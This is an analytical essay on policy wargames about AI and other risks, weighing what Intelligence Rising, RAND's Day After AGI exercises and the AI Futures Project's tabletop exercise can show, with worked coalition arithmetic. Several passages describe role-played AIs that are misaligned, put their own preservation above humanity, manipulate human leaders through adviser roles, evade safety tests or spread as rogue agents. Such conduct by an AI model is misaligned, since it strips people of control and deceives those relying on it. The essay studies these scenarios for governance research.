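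Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that no team delayed deploying radically transformative AI because of imminent safety concerns, although the facilitator explicitly offered that choice in almost all games. This is probably the most informative finding in the paper, because it doesn't depend on anyone remembering how often something happened, and a facilitator would be likely to remember an exception. It is also surprising, since so many of the players were already concerned about AI safety and would be expected to be more cautious than the average executive.

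The structure of the game may explain some of why teams deployed rather than waited. Teams often reached the top level on the final move, sometimes several at once. A team that waits at that point has no later move in which to benefit, and its rivals may deploy anyway. A real company would not have a known final move. Players also face no real consequences if the game ends badly. The finding is good evidence that people who care about safety can argue themselves into deploying when a rival is close and time is short, but much weaker evidence that no real company would wait.

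Some teams did show restraint earlier, agreeing to pause before anyone reached the top level to check whether the technology was safe. These games often ended better, though Gruetzemacher and colleagues concede that such caution is perhaps less realistic. Still, the contrast suggests that a pause is easier to arrange before the top level is within reach. A designer could test this by offering the same pause at different points in the game.

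Losing teams behaved badly too. In quite a few games, the runner-up attacked the leader to stop it from deploying, usually with cyber operations or military force. The facilitators think these players saw their rival's deployment as a threat to their state's existence, because no treaty covered what would happen to everyone else afterwards. In a few games, players used nuclear weapons. Military conflict never improved an ending. It destroyed data centres, deprived the world of safety research and gave everyone a reason to rush deployment.

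Theft was among the most common events in all the games. Teams stole a rival's trained AI model or the secrets of how to build one, and the victims often did not find out until late. Surprisingly often, one side led in AI research late in the game while the other led in cyber power. A successful theft on the last move could then turn a clear lead into a tie, and ties are dangerous under the safety rule.

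Computing power was another cause of conflict. In around a third of the most recent games, it was the main reason for Chinese action towards Taiwan, which led to an invasion to seize the island's chip factories. This slowed the American companies considerably but did not stop AI progress. The facilitators judged that Taiwan often comes up without deciding the result. A group that played only once and saw an invasion might well have concluded that the result depended on Taiwan.

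### What happened to the agreements

Agreements to slow down or to develop the technology jointly were rare, and players often broke them. Under an optional rule, once the parties had signed, the facilitator secretly asked each one whether it would comply or try to cheat, and indicated how easy cheating would be, given the effort the parties had put into verification. Usually at least one team with a lot of research capacity chose to cheat.

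The players freely chose to cheat, which fits what most people would fear about an AI treaty, but secretly asking them whether they would like to also somewhat encourages it. In a real government, someone would have to propose cheating, find the money and recruit hundreds of people who could keep quiet, any of whom might object or leak. The game's rule skips these steps, so it probably makes cheating look more likely than it is. Only a few games had such an agreement, so the claim that defections are common could rest on a handful of cases.

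Many games ended in last-minute negotiations, which usually failed to find terms that both governments could accept. When the parties did draft an agreement quickly, one of them often broke it, and the game ended in cyberattacks or fighting. Gruetzemacher and colleagues conclude that a good outcome is most likely if governments recognise the problem early, build trust over years and sign treaties with strict verification. That may be right, but a game can't test years of trust-building very well. The 43 games averaged about four and a half hours, and two years of diplomacy had to fit into a single move.

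The facilitators also came to believe that an agreement has to promise the losing side that it will keep its own form of government, but they saw that such a promise would be hard to enforce. Suppose China agrees that, if it builds the technology first, Western states may still develop systems of their own. Once China has a decisive advantage, it could go back on its word. The facilitators thought the parties would have to build the promise into the AI systems themselves and inspect each other's most secret work to check that it was there. They know of no precedent for cooperation that close. This part of the paper is convincing because the problem is real regardless of how often it arose in play.

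American elections also damaged trust. When the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican, the new president often abandoned the previous strategy, other countries stopped relying on American commitments, and the game tended to end badly. The facilitators take this as further evidence that American political stability matters for AI risk. But they report that even American players found it hard to switch from playing a president of one party to playing one of the other, and that their players were mostly young, educated and affluent people from Europe and North America. The games may therefore show how such people imagine a Republican president would act rather than how one actually would.

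The same doubt applies to the players' portrayal of China as at least as careful about AI safety as the United States and generally more consistent. Most of the players were Western, and facilitators observed that they were less comfortable in Chinese roles than in Western ones. Gruetzemacher and colleagues add that even players who were confident in a role may not have portrayed it accurately.

### Findings that began as rules

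For several of the recurring patterns, the rules or the facilitator had already done much of the work.

| What the facilitators observed | What the designers or facilitators contributed |
|---|---|
| Governments made policy slowly and mostly in reaction to events | The designers built the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early |
| China could nationalise AI companies more easily than the United States could | American attempts had to pass extra checks, which stood for opposition in Congress or legal challenges |
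| Global stability nearly always fell, for example from 7 out of 10 to 2 or 3 by the fourth move | New AI applications came with predefined harms that players had to deal with |
| American politics disrupted long-term plans | An election took place every second move, and a dice roll adjusted for circumstances decided it |
| Several teams reached the top level together | The facilitator sometimes announced an independent breakthrough that was open to everyone |

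These rules are plausible. Microsoft probably is harder to nationalise than Baidu. But when designers write that belief into the rules, seeing it in play teaches them nothing new about nationalisation, though it may teach them how players respond to the rule. For instance, American teams turned to partnerships with companies, and the companies usually kept the final decision on deployment. The alignment of companies with their own governments raises similar questions about the choice of parties.

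The findings on theft, delayed deployment and broken agreements are better evidence because the players could have acted differently under the same rules. But much still depended on the facilitator's rulings.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that the three facilitators pushed the story in particular directions, both explicitly and implicitly. The facilitators also helped to design the game, ran it, supplied the data and wrote the paper. They are similar in age, gender and academic affiliation. They resolved difficult actions, such as a nationalisation or a safety check, in different ways, which makes their games harder to compare. They also regularly exchanged lessons, so their agreement does not amount to three independent observations.

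The facilitators' own views changed as well. They became more worried about a war over AI, and more willing to accept a Chinese victory in the race if an agreement protected the autonomy of Western states. These changes could easily affect how they run later games. A facilitator who has watched several wars break out may be quicker to treat the next ambiguous move as an escalation, which would make another war in the game more likely and reinforce the facilitator's expectation of war.

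The choice of parties is another limitation. Small companies appeared only as outside shocks, although Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that start-ups were producing the best AI systems by 2024. The paper also leaves out games from 2023 onwards that used a new "policy tree", a set of rules based on research into how to govern advanced AI. Keeping different versions apart was reasonable, but it means the findings about unimaginative governments come only from games in which officials had to think up their policies unaided. Gruetzemacher and colleagues would like other teams to build their own AI games and compare results. The AI Futures Project has an exercise on the same subject.

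The paper ends by recommending that real governments assess whether strict regulation may be necessary before scientists agree that AI is harmful, and that they study nationalisation early so that they don't have to improvise it. It also recommends that companies and states make coordination on safety a priority. These recommendations may all be sensible, but the games support them only by showing that players without such preparations often got into trouble, and the designers had largely chosen what trouble players would face. The 43 games offer little to persuade someone who already doubts that AI will advance this quickly or that being first will bring decisive power.

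### RAND's Day After AGI exercises

RAND's exercises are much smaller in scope. They concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), hypothetical AI that many people define as matching humans at every intellectual task, though RAND notes that there is no agreed definition. In the American version, 10 to 16 people spend two hours playing the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the President on national security. The facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. The players hear about a crisis, discuss options prepared by their fictional staffs, and recommend what the President should do. In the second move, the situation changes, usually for the worse, and they advise again.

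| Scenario | Report published | Runs | Crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Moonshots | October 2025 | 6 | China starts a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. An American company then says it has got there and asks for government support. |
| Robot Insurgency | October 2025 | 4 | A cyberattack of unknown origin disrupts the United States and leaves 26 people dead in Los Angeles. A week later, the government learns that AI agents outside anyone's control carried it out and are spreading. |
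| Viral Uplift | April 2026 | 10 | A virus generated with AI escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while governments and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. |

These games simulate short periods rather than the long run. *Robot Insurgency* is set 12 to 18 months in the future, its two moves are a week apart, and players assume that politics and technology are otherwise much as they are today, so it is closer to a state game. It matters for long-run governance mainly because an institution meant to last for decades will have to survive short, severe crises.

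The players are also all on the same side. They disagree about what to advise, but nobody plays China, the AI company or the rogue agents, so nobody can refuse their offers or take advantage of their mistakes. The exercises therefore can't show how powers bargain, though they do show how people give advice under pressure.

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on the four runs of Robot Insurgency. Its main finding is that the players' advice depended on who they thought was responsible for the attack. If they blamed China, they considered it an act of war and wanted to pre-empt Chinese action elsewhere, for instance in the Taiwan Strait. If they blamed a rogue AI, they wanted to cooperate with China quickly to lock down networks. A government can hardly do both at once, so the players asked for better ways to trace an attack and for measures that would be worth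 taking whoever was behind it, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised.

Unsurprisingly, the players cared about who was responsible for the attack, because in the first move they had to decide how to respond without knowing. They added that the likely responses exclude each other, so a wrong guess would do more than waste a few days. That point is useful to planners even if they don't believe this particular attack would happen.

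In the second move, all four groups said that cooperation with other countries, including China, would be vital, and that it would be useful to already have a private channel to Beijing on rogue AI. The idea is less likely to have come from one forceful person because the groups' members were so different. The fourth group consisted of eleven current or former government officials, while the third had only one, along with eleven analysts, nine of them junior. But all the groups were advising the same imaginary president from similar briefings, and there was no Chinese team to argue that the AI agents appeared to be American.

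The four groups listed many things the government should have, including a way to shut down selected machines, secure communications, backups for food and finance systems, and weapons against a rogue AI. Their ideas even included electromagnetic pulse weapons. Some of these would be enormously expensive, but the players had no budget to stay within. Asking for everything is reasonable in a two-hour crisis, but a planner can't tell from the list what to buy first. Smith and colleagues propose rerunning the scenario with some of these capabilities already in place. This would be more informative, because the players might find that they still didn't know what to do.

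*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports a disagreement among players of *Two Moonshots*. Those who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain an important advantage favoured a more aggressive response, faster than normal government procedure allows. Those who worried more about the danger to humanity were willing to give up some of America's advantage to reach an understanding with China. Both groups had heard the same briefing, and their advice followed from beliefs they probably held before they arrived. Better preparation alone would not remove this disagreement, and the exercise could not show which group was right.

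This helps explain the attacks in Intelligence Rising. The losing teams attacked because they believed that coming second would be a disaster, and a team that didn't believe this would have had less reason to attack. If so, whether AGI gives a lasting advantage to whoever gets it first is worth more study than how any particular game ended. Predd and colleagues report that their players wanted the government to be able to assess this quickly.

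The later exercises have the same basic form. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on the Viral Uplift exercise, whose 119 participants gave the highest priority to better biological surveillance and early warning. Their advice depended on questions such as whether AI merely makes biological weapons easier to produce or changes the threat altogether, and whether governments should restrict AI models or concentrate on the people who might misuse them. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on three more exercises, in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played members of a cabinet. Their real jobs were closer to their roles than those of most Intelligence Rising players, but again each group advised a single government.

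RAND presents the series mainly as preparation. Its *"Day After" AGI Games* page claims hundreds of simulations and describes them as a way for officials to practise decisions and test strategies. Rich Girven, who co-wrote the *Viral Uplift* report, writes that the aim is preparedness, not prediction, but he also calls the sessions a "growing empirical base" for understanding how people reason about AGI.

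The claim about preparation is modest and plausible, but a list of what the players discussed doesn't show that they would now handle a crisis better. To show that, someone would have to test them afterwards or compare them with people who had only read the briefing. The claim about an empirical base is more ambitious. The three American reports cover twenty runs. In *Robot Insurgency*, note-takers recorded the discussion and analysts who had watched it picked out the main issues, which is better than relying on memory several years later. But the organisers made small changes to the scenario between runs, and 33 of the 50 players were analysts from RAND and elsewhere, not current or former officials. Smith and colleagues call their results an initial view and are waiting to judge which policies are best until they have enough runs to look for trends, which seems right.

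### Two games on other subjects

*Utopia or Oblivion?*, the online game whose scenario began in 2026 and then jumped to 2036, ran from 25 March to 10 April 2021. The Canadian Department of National Defence and Johns Hopkins University hosted it. Valens Global, a company that designs such games, built it around three trends: climate change, non-state groups' use of new technologies as weapons, and changing ideas about sovereignty.

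Gartenstein-Ross and Urban claim that games are a good way for governments to think about the future, because players have to look at an issue from several points of view and then deal with the consequences of their decisions. They do not present the game's ending as a forecast. Their evidence is the literature on games and the company's own experience, including this single run. No second group read about the same three trends without playing, so the run can't show that the game taught more than a good briefing would have. Gartenstein-Ross founded and runs Valens Global, which is another reason to want such a comparison.

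Gartenstein-Ross and Urban argue that a game was not necessarily bad if its forecast turns out to be wrong. According to press reports, games at the US Department of Defense found that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would probably succeed. If China invaded and failed, the reason might be that the warning had led Taiwan and its allies to prepare. They are right, and the same is true of any forecast that people act on, but the argument could be used to excuse any game whose forecast was wrong. Organisers can avoid this by writing down what they expect to happen if nobody changes course, and which changes would alter the result. Critics could then check whether anyone had made those changes.

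*Food Chain Reaction* was a two-day game about the world's food supply, held in Washington in November 2015. The conservation group WWF and the Center for American Progress, a think tank, organised it with the food companies Cargill and Mars. The research organisation CNA designed it. About 65 people played in eight teams representing Brazil, China, India, the United States, the European Union, Africa, international institutions, and business. The game covered the decade from 2020 to 2030, with extreme weather and two surges in food prices. Near the end, the American, European, Chinese and Indian teams agreed on a global carbon tax and a cap on emissions.

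The game ended far more cooperatively than most runs of Intelligence Rising, probably in part because of its subject. A failed harvest can hurt every importing country at once, and a food crisis has no equivalent of reaching the top of the technology tree first. The setting probably mattered too, since experts who accept a conservation group's invitation are likely to favor a carbon tax, and none of them had to win an election after raising fuel prices. The game was run only once, so nobody can separate these explanations. The agreement shows that people who know food and trade well could see a route from a food crisis to a climate deal. That route is worth examining, but the agreement is little reason to expect governments to take it.

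## How does the construction of a game shape the coalitions that form?

A **coalition** is a set of parties that coordinate their actions or pool their power during a game. The four teams that agreed on a carbon tax in *Food Chain Reaction* formed one, and so did the teams in Intelligence Rising that agreed to pause AI research. These players chose their own partners, but only from the parties the designers had included, and they had limited power and time to bargain with. Designers can therefore make some coalitions likely and others impossible before play begins.

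### Three parties and a threshold

Suppose parties A, B and C hold 45, 35 and 20 units of power, and any group with at least 51 units can impose a treaty on everyone else. The units could stand for votes, money or computing capacity. Any pair can win, because A and B have 80 units together, A and C have 65, and B and C have 55. B can win with either A or C, even though C has less than half of A's power.

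If the designer raises the threshold to 66, A and B are the only pair that can win, because A and C together fall one unit short. C has as much power as before, but a winning coalition no longer needs it. At 81, A and B also fall one unit short, so all three parties have to agree and C can block a treaty as easily as A can.

Suppose the designer returns the threshold to 51 and splits C into two parties, D and E, with 10 units each. A can win with any one partner. Without A, B needs both D and E to win, and A has to tempt only one of them away to break that coalition.

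Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik devised a standard way to measure these differences. For every possible order of the parties, they add up the parties' power from first to last until the total reaches the threshold. A party's index is the share of orders in which its power brings the total up to the threshold.

| Parties | Power needed | Smallest winning coalitions | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 45, B 35, C 20 | 51 | AB, AC, BC | A, B and C 1/3 each |
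| A 45, B 35, C 20 | 66 | AB | A and B 1/2 each, C 0 |
| A 45, B 35, C 20 | 81 | ABC | A, B and C 1/3 each |
| A 45, B 35, D 10, E 10 | 51 | AB, AD, AE, BDE | A 1/2; B, D and E 1/6 each |

By this measure, C's side loses nothing from the split, since C had a third and D and E have a sixth each. But B's index falls from a third to a sixth and A's rises by the same amount, although neither has gained or lost a unit of power. B, with 35 units, is now in the same position as D with 10. With a threshold of 81, the split would hurt C's side. A and B would need only one of the two small parties, so neither small party would keep C's veto, and their combined index would be a sixth.

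The index treats every order as equally likely, but in real politics some orders are more likely than others. If A and B are enemies, their 80 units may never end up on the same side. Calculating the index before a game is still useful because it shows the designer what the numbers alone will encourage players to do.

### Who gets a seat

Designers often split or merge parties for practical reasons. Finn and Rosenbaum's catch-all green team, for instance, combines several possible coalition partners into one. In some games, this will give them a veto they wouldn't have separately.

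The number of parties also limits which coalitions can form. Two parties can form only one coalition, three can form four coalitions of two or more members, and five can form 26. In a game with only two states, no third state can join one against the other or mediate between them.

The tested version of D. Scott Phoenix's *The Endgame*, a short game about AI that roughly forty people tried in Berkeley, had only two states, the United States and China. An earlier version included the European Union, but its players reportedly found little to do. In the playtest, the United States and China went to war early. A game designer who played it worried afterwards that having just two states might presuppose conflict, and he preferred a small group of major powers whose alliances could change. One war in one playtest doesn't show that he was right, but a designer who wants to know whether great powers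 would form a coalition should probably include more than two.

Representing a group in a game is of little use unless its players have something to do. Three players in the same game represented the public. They spent two rounds complaining, then decided to launch some sort of coup against the American government, which nobody resolved. They had no votes to cast and no fixed resources, because the game master's discretion was the main limit on what any team could do. They might not have turned to a coup if they had been able to vote the government out.

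### Riker's prediction

The political scientist William Riker argued in 1962 that when several coalitions could win, the winners would form a **minimal winning coalition**, which *Minimal winning coalitions in weighted-majority voting games* defines as one that stops winning if any member leaves. The intuition is that an unneeded member still wants a share of the prize.

Principia Cybernetica Web's *Size Principle* lists the conditions on which Riker's argument depends. The game must be zero-sum, meaning the winners gain exactly what the losers lose. Players must be rational, have perfect information, and be allowed to pay each other for support. Riker predicted that people in real situations resembling such a game would build coalitions only as large as they believe will ensure a win.

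With A, B and C and a threshold of 51, this rules out a coalition of all three but doesn't choose between the pairs. A stricter version would choose the pair with the least power to spare, which is B and C, with 55. That leaves the strongest party with nothing, so weakness can be an advantage in bargaining. *Minimal winning coalitions in weighted-majority voting games* reports that Brams and Fishburn showed in 1995 that parties with less weight tend to have less bargaining power when minimal winning coalitions form, but that the trend reverses for some of these coalitions.

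*A Research Note on the Size of Winning Coalitions* also challenges Riker's mathematics, presenting counter-examples and concluding that his principle is unsound in general. It derives a weaker rule that sets an upper limit on how many players can come out ahead but still allows a winning coalition to include members it does not need.

For long-run governance, the assumptions are a bigger problem than the proof. A treaty on pandemics or dangerous AI is not zero-sum, because a party left outside it can start the disaster the members want to prevent. Information is never perfect either. Suppose A and C appear to have 65 units together, but C has exaggerated and holds only 5. Their actual total is 50, one too few. If A suspects this, it will want B in the coalition too, as sensible insurance.

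Riker's principle is therefore most useful to a designer as a warning. If the rules make players compete for a fixed prize and they form a coalition just big enough to win, they have done what the rules rewarded, so the result is weak evidence about whether real governments would shut anyone out.

### When power shifts during the game

The parties in the example keep the same power throughout. Brody (1963), in *Some systemic effects of the spread of nuclear weapons technology*, studied what happens to alliances when power shifts. He used the Inter-Nation Simulation, the game with invented countries that Guetzkow and his colleagues developed. Its programmed rules determine many of the economic and political consequences of the players' decisions.

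Brody ran the simulation seventeen times, with seven nations in each run. The nations began in two blocs, and only the leader of each bloc had nuclear weapons. Partway through each run, the weapons spread to other nations. Members then felt less threatened by the opposing bloc and more threatened from within their own, and the division into two blocs began to break down.

The likely mechanism is that a small ally without nuclear weapons needs its leader's protection and tolerates a lot to keep it. Once the ally has its own weapons, it needs the leader less, and the leader has one more nuclear power to worry about. This can happen without the players becoming less loyal by temperament.

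Seventeen runs are a lot for a game with human players, and one unusually forceful person can't explain a pattern that recurs across them. But players also gain experience and grudges during a run, which could explain the pattern. The natural check is to compare these runs with others of the same length in which the weapons never spread.

It is less clear whether nations in the simulation behave like real ones. Bremer (1970), in *National and International Systems*, replaced the players with programmed rules and compared both versions with real countries. He tested how three national characteristics related to fourteen kinds of behaviour. The version with human players matched the real world in just under half of these relationships, and the all-computer version in about two-thirds. By some structural measures, both versions most resembled the European states of the early nineteenth century,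 which is a problem for a study of nuclear weapons. Bremer did not test alliances in particular, so his comparison doesn't refute Brody's result. But it does mean that the result is better evidence for a mechanism, that allies drift apart when they stop needing protection, than for a forecast of what any real alliance would do.

Bremer's computer model matched real trends better when each period stood for a decade rather than a year, because its simulated nations changed too fast for annual steps. A designer can therefore turn a five-year coalition into a fifty-year one by changing how much time each move represents, without changing anything the players did.

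### What counts as winning

The designer who had played *The Endgame* wanted to build a larger version, a "megagame" with dozens of players in many teams, and had to decide whether anyone could win it.

The first was to give each party its own public victory condition. The United States, for example, would win if three stated things were true at the end. If the AI met its condition, every other party would lose. He expected players to see that they should restrain the AI, but that they might also win by sabotaging a rival.

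His other option was to have no victory conditions and see what happened. This felt more scientific to him, but he was not satisfied because he also wanted the game to be fun. He thought a general rule, such as victory for whoever controls a certain share of the world's data centres, would defeat the purpose of a game about a threat to everyone's existence.

Small differences in a victory condition can decide whether a coalition forms. Suppose three human parties face an AI (the odds here are invented). If the humans cooperate fully, the AI loses 90 per cent of the time. If one party sabotages the others, the AI loses only 60 per cent of the time, but the saboteur is then in a stronger position among the survivors.

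| | AI loses | A party's chance if only one human party can win | A party's chance if all human parties win together |
|---|---|---|---|
| It cooperates | 90% | 90% × 1/3 = 30% | 90% |
| It sabotages the others | 60% | 60% × 2/3 = 40% | 60% |

If only one human party can win, a party benefits from sabotage, even though it makes disaster four times as likely. If all the human parties win together, they benefit from cooperating, although the AI is equally dangerous in both versions. An observer who didn't know the victory condition might draw opposite conclusions from the two versions about whether people can cooperate against a common threat.

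Leaving out the victory condition doesn't remove this problem. Players still have to decide what their party wants, and they will do so based on their own beliefs or on whatever makes the game more exciting. If one player thinks China wants security and another thinks it wants supremacy, a coalition with China will look possible in one run and hopeless in the next. RAND's social scientists accepted this in the 1950s. They named no winner and relied on specialists to know what a government would want, but a game for the general public doesn't have those specialists.

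For research, it makes sense to describe each party's interests in the briefing but not to score them. After the game, the designers can ask the players what they were trying to achieve. If two runs ended with different coalitions, the answers would show whether the players disagreed about how to reach a goal or pursued different goals.

### Private talks

In the earlier example with A, B and C and a threshold of 51, suppose the winning pair divides a prize of 100. A and B agree to take 50 each. C, who would get nothing, offers B 60 and keeps 40. A can then offer C 50, which is better than 40 and leaves B with nothing. B then has a reason to make A or C a better offer.

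This can go on forever because some pair can always do better by leaving. For no pair to have a reason to leave, each of the three pairs would have to get at least 100, so their totals would have to add up to at least 300. But each party belongs to two pairs, so the three totals always add up to 200, however the parties divide the prize.

In practice, the rules about talking determine how far the cycle runs. If everybody sits at one table, A hears C's offer to B and can answer at once. If C can talk to B privately, A may not learn that B has switched sides until the control team announces the results. One of the Banff groups proposed a secret offer to India, which would have used this kind of private channel. In closed play, where the control team carries the messages, every offer takes time, and a pair that agreed early may survive because nobody broke it up in time.

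Limits on negotiation have a similar effect. Gartenstein-Ross and Urban allowed each of their six teams to conclude two negotiations per turn. If every negotiation involved two teams, at most six of the fifteen possible pairs could reach an agreement in a turn. The limit protected existing coalitions from rival offers and made broad coalitions slower to form.

### Whether promises bind

If the control team enforces every signed agreement, the players who sign first have an advantage. Once players A and B sign, C can't win either of them over with a better offer, and the game is over. If no agreement is binding, the players know this and may not bother to negotiate at all.

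Most real treaties fall in between. A government can break one, but it risks discovery and punishment. Suppose a party gains 10 by cheating and loses 40 if the others find out. Cheating is worthwhile only if the chance of discovery is below a quarter, since a quarter of 40 is 10. Players will probably break treaties if the control team sets the chance at 20 per cent, and will keep more of them if it sets the chance at 30 per cent. They will rightly feel that they made a hard choice about trust, but the control team set the odds. A referee who decides case by case may not know what chance of discovery the rulings imply, even though the players are constantly trying to guess it.

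The threshold also affects how well promises hold. When all three parties have to agree, C can't lure B away from A, because B and C can't win by themselves. Any division that gives every party something is therefore stable, but it is also harder to reach, because each party can hold out for a larger share. Designers should expect fewer coalitions under unanimity than under a bare majority, but should expect them to last longer. People who draft charters for real institutions face the same trade-off, so it is worth studying in a game, provided that the designers report the threshold along with the result.

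### When the game starts and stops

The bargaining over the prize of 100 has no natural end, so the coalition recorded depends on when the control team stops it. The team will record a coalition of B and C if it stops after the second offer, but A and C if it stops one offer later. Neither result shows which coalition the parties prefer. Before reporting that a coalition formed, organisers should check how long it had existed and whether anybody was still trying to break it.

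A game's starting date determines which coalitions already exist and how much time players have left to build others. The members of the CSIS climate club and the nations in Brody's two blocs started in coalitions they did not have to negotiate.

A late start can also leave a party without enough time to build the coalition it knows it needs. This became a point of dispute in a game about AI.

### The AI Futures Project's exercise

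The AI Futures Project, a research group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems help build their successors and superhuman AI exists by the end of 2027. The scenario has two endings, one of them disastrous. The project also runs a tabletop exercise in which players can look for other endings.

Steven Adler, an AI researcher, took part in the exercise and described how it worked. A dozen people played roles that included the President of the United States and his chief of staff, and one man represented everyone working on AI safety. A facilitator from the project guided them. Each 30-minute round represented a few months, during which AI progressed at the pace of the forecast.

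Adler played the AI and began by rolling dice to determine its values, because the project's staff, like many researchers, believe that nobody yet knows how to make an AI system behave as its makers want. The roll made his character *misaligned*, meaning that its goals conflicted with those of the humans. If forced to choose, it would put its own preservation ahead of what was right for humanity, though it was not evil. It also grew more capable every round, including at training more powerful systems. Adler pointed out that a real superintelligence would make better plans than his.

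This design adds a kind of party that older political games did not have. The human players need the AI's help to compete with each other, so all of them are tempted to ally with it, though they understand its aims less than any other party's. The outcome also depends heavily on dice rolls. The same coalition between a government and its AI might save everyone after a good roll or cause humanity to lose after a bad one.

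A later play of the exercise raised the question of how many AI parties there should be. The player in the AI role controlled systems that had different instructions and often came into conflict. One critic objected that a handful of factions was too few, since thousands or millions of copies of the same model could each pursue a different user's goals. An organiser replied that computing power was very unevenly distributed. The systems in OpenAI's data centres shared essentially the same instructions and made up about 20 per cent of all AIs at the start and a little more than half at one point. The five largest factions controlled roughly 90 per cent of the world's computing power, money and access to influential people.

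This is the question of splitting C again, on a larger scale. If one faction holds half of the computing power, the organiser is right that thousands of tiny ones would make little difference to most coalitions. But whoever designed the game chose those figures and decided that all of the systems in the largest faction shared one set of aims. If users' instructions divided them, that faction could be much smaller, and the humans might find allies among the AIs.

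### Two plays with opposite endings

One player compared two versions of the exercise after taking part in both. In the version called "Plan A", the American government was far more worried about AI, and far more competent, than the players expected a real one to be. It led an international agreement to pause AI development for as long as possible. The pause held, and the humans won easily.

In "Optimal China", the Chinese government was the worried and competent party. It regarded both human extinction and American dominance of AI as unacceptable. The AI companies, Europe and the other parties behaved roughly as the players expected them to in reality. No pause saved the humans this time, and the AIs won easily.

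The player attributed the difference to bargaining leverage, which depends on what each side expects if the talks fail. Without a deal, the United States would probably win the race and accept some risk that the AI takes over. China would probably lose, so it would accept almost any American proposal that gave it a share of the future. In Plan A, China drafted a counterproposal, but even an economic partner like Brazil was afraid to oppose the Americans by supporting it. When China proposed a pause, it had nothing to offer that the United States lacked. China could lead in safety and put all its resources into catching up on computing power, and still be in a difficult position if the American government and the leading company didn't care about the danger.

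Suppose, using invented numbers, that each government values leading the world in AI at 100, a shared pause at 60, coming second at 10 and an AI takeover at 0. Suppose also that the United States is sure to win the race unless the AI takes over. If it thinks a takeover has a 30 per cent chance, racing is worth 70 to it and it refuses the pause. If it thinks the chance is 50 per cent, racing is worth only 50 and it agrees. It prefers the pause whenever it puts the risk above 40 per cent. China would come second, so at a 30 per cent risk racing is worth only 7 to it, and it strongly prefers the pause.

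Judging by these numbers, whether the stronger side believes in the danger matters much more than which government proposes the pause. But the two plays changed both factors together, because the worried government in Plan A was also the most powerful. A third version, in which a worried United States waits for China to make the first offer, would help separate their effects.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, gave a different explanation. He agreed that China's position was rough, but thought its players could have been bolder and pressed harder for a deal early on. He wanted to try again to see whether China could win. The scenario also began only about nine months before superintelligence. If a round covers three months, China had about three rounds to persuade a reluctant superpower and build a coalition from almost nothing.

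The two explanations are compatible, and both predict that China would fail, whether because it lacked leverage or because it was timid or short of time. To tell them apart, the organisers would have to let China start two years earlier and instruct its players to take risks, while keeping the American lead in computing power the same. If China still failed in most runs, the leverage explanation would look much stronger. The organisers would learn little if the lead were allowed to change, because China might use the two extra years to catch up and gain the leverage it had lacked.

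The plays could also have differed in the AI's goals, among other things, because these were drawn at random from a set that included harmless goals, misaligned goals and mixtures. In Optimal China, the AI wanted power but observed some ethical limits, and the American companies' safety tests missed this because they checked mainly for flagrant misbehaviour. If the AI had drawn harmless goals, the same failed diplomacy might have ended well, so whether the AIs won is a poor measure of how well the humans cooperated.

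The AI was also very good at persuasion. Once it reached a certain level, everyone with strategic importance had to have an AI adviser, and the AIs used every conflict between the humans to advance their own goals. The AI side could talk privately with every other party, an advantage no other party had and few coalitions could survive. The player doubted that real systems would be as persuasive as those in the exercise. If he is right, the game made human coalitions look more fragile than they are.

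Power also shifted during play. When non-nuclear missiles destroyed data centres and much of the world's computing stock, Taiwan became more important because its factories made the replacements. If Taiwan makes 2 units a month, its monthly output equals 2 per cent of a world stock of 100 units, but 10 per cent of the stock after an attack that leaves only 20. Players may therefore need a coalition partner in the third round that they did not need in the second.

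### Changing one feature

Rerunning a game with one feature changed, as Tritten and Masterson recommend, also shows whether a coalition depends on that feature. In *The Inter-Nation Simulation Project*, Thorson (1974) treats a simulation as a combination of the system it represents, the representation, and the statements that describe how the representation operates. Changing any of them produces a new simulation. A run with a different threshold is therefore a different game, and if the designer has also changed the briefing and the victory conditions, nobody can tell which change mattered. Thorson adds that an explicit model makes such tests much easier, because the researcher can alter it slightly or drastically and look at the results.

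The Heritage Foundation's *Nuclear Games* describes an exercise in which seven players faced a world with several nuclear powers and the designers varied how widespread missile defences were. As defences spread, the players became more willing to give up offensive weapons and less inclined to threaten each other. Heritage has long argued for missile defence, so a sceptic will want to know how well the defences worked in the game and who decided that. But it is at least clear what the designers changed, and a sceptic could repeat the game with defences that often fail.

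Some of this testing needs no players. In the original example, B and C have 55 units against a threshold of 51, so their coalition fails if the threshold rises by more than 4. A and C would still succeed after a rise of 14, and A and B after a rise of 29. The strict version of Riker's principle favours the coalition with the least power to spare, which is also the one that depends most on the designer's numbers. The figures for power are nearly always rough estimates, and B and C would fall short if B's strength had been overestimated by five units.

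Designers can do the same with the other mechanisms before they look for a second set of players. They can ask who could win if the European Union were three parties, or how likely discovery would have to be for cheating to no longer be worthwhile. The cases worth replaying are those where a small change reverses the answer. An obvious test for the pause in Plan A is to halve the American lead in computing power, leave Washington as worried about AI as before, and see whether China still signs and Brazil is still afraid to support a Chinese counterproposal.

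## How well do role-played outcomes predict real decisions?

Researchers can test whether role play predicts real decisions by disguising a real conflict that has already ended and asking people who don't recognise it to play it out. Kesten Green, a forecasting researcher, and J. Scott Armstrong of the Wharton School did this with eight conflicts. In about three plays out of five, the players reached the decision that the real parties had made. Nobody can yet test a game about 2070 this way, so any judgment of how far to trust one has to start from conflicts like these.

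### Eight disguised conflicts

In the role-plays described in *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green, 2002), each player read a description of one role and then an account of the conflict that stopped before the decision. The players formed groups with one person in each role and negotiated until they agreed or ran out of time. They then picked the option on a short list that matched their decision. Most players were university students with no special knowledge of the subject.

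In one conflict, nurses had gone on strike because management offered them a much smaller pay rise than it had given intensive care nurses and junior doctors. Two players were managers, two were union negotiators and one was a mediator, whom both sides had to accept if they hadn't settled within 30 minutes. Eighteen of the 22 groups picked the real settlement, including two that never reached an agreement and instead said what they thought they would have decided.

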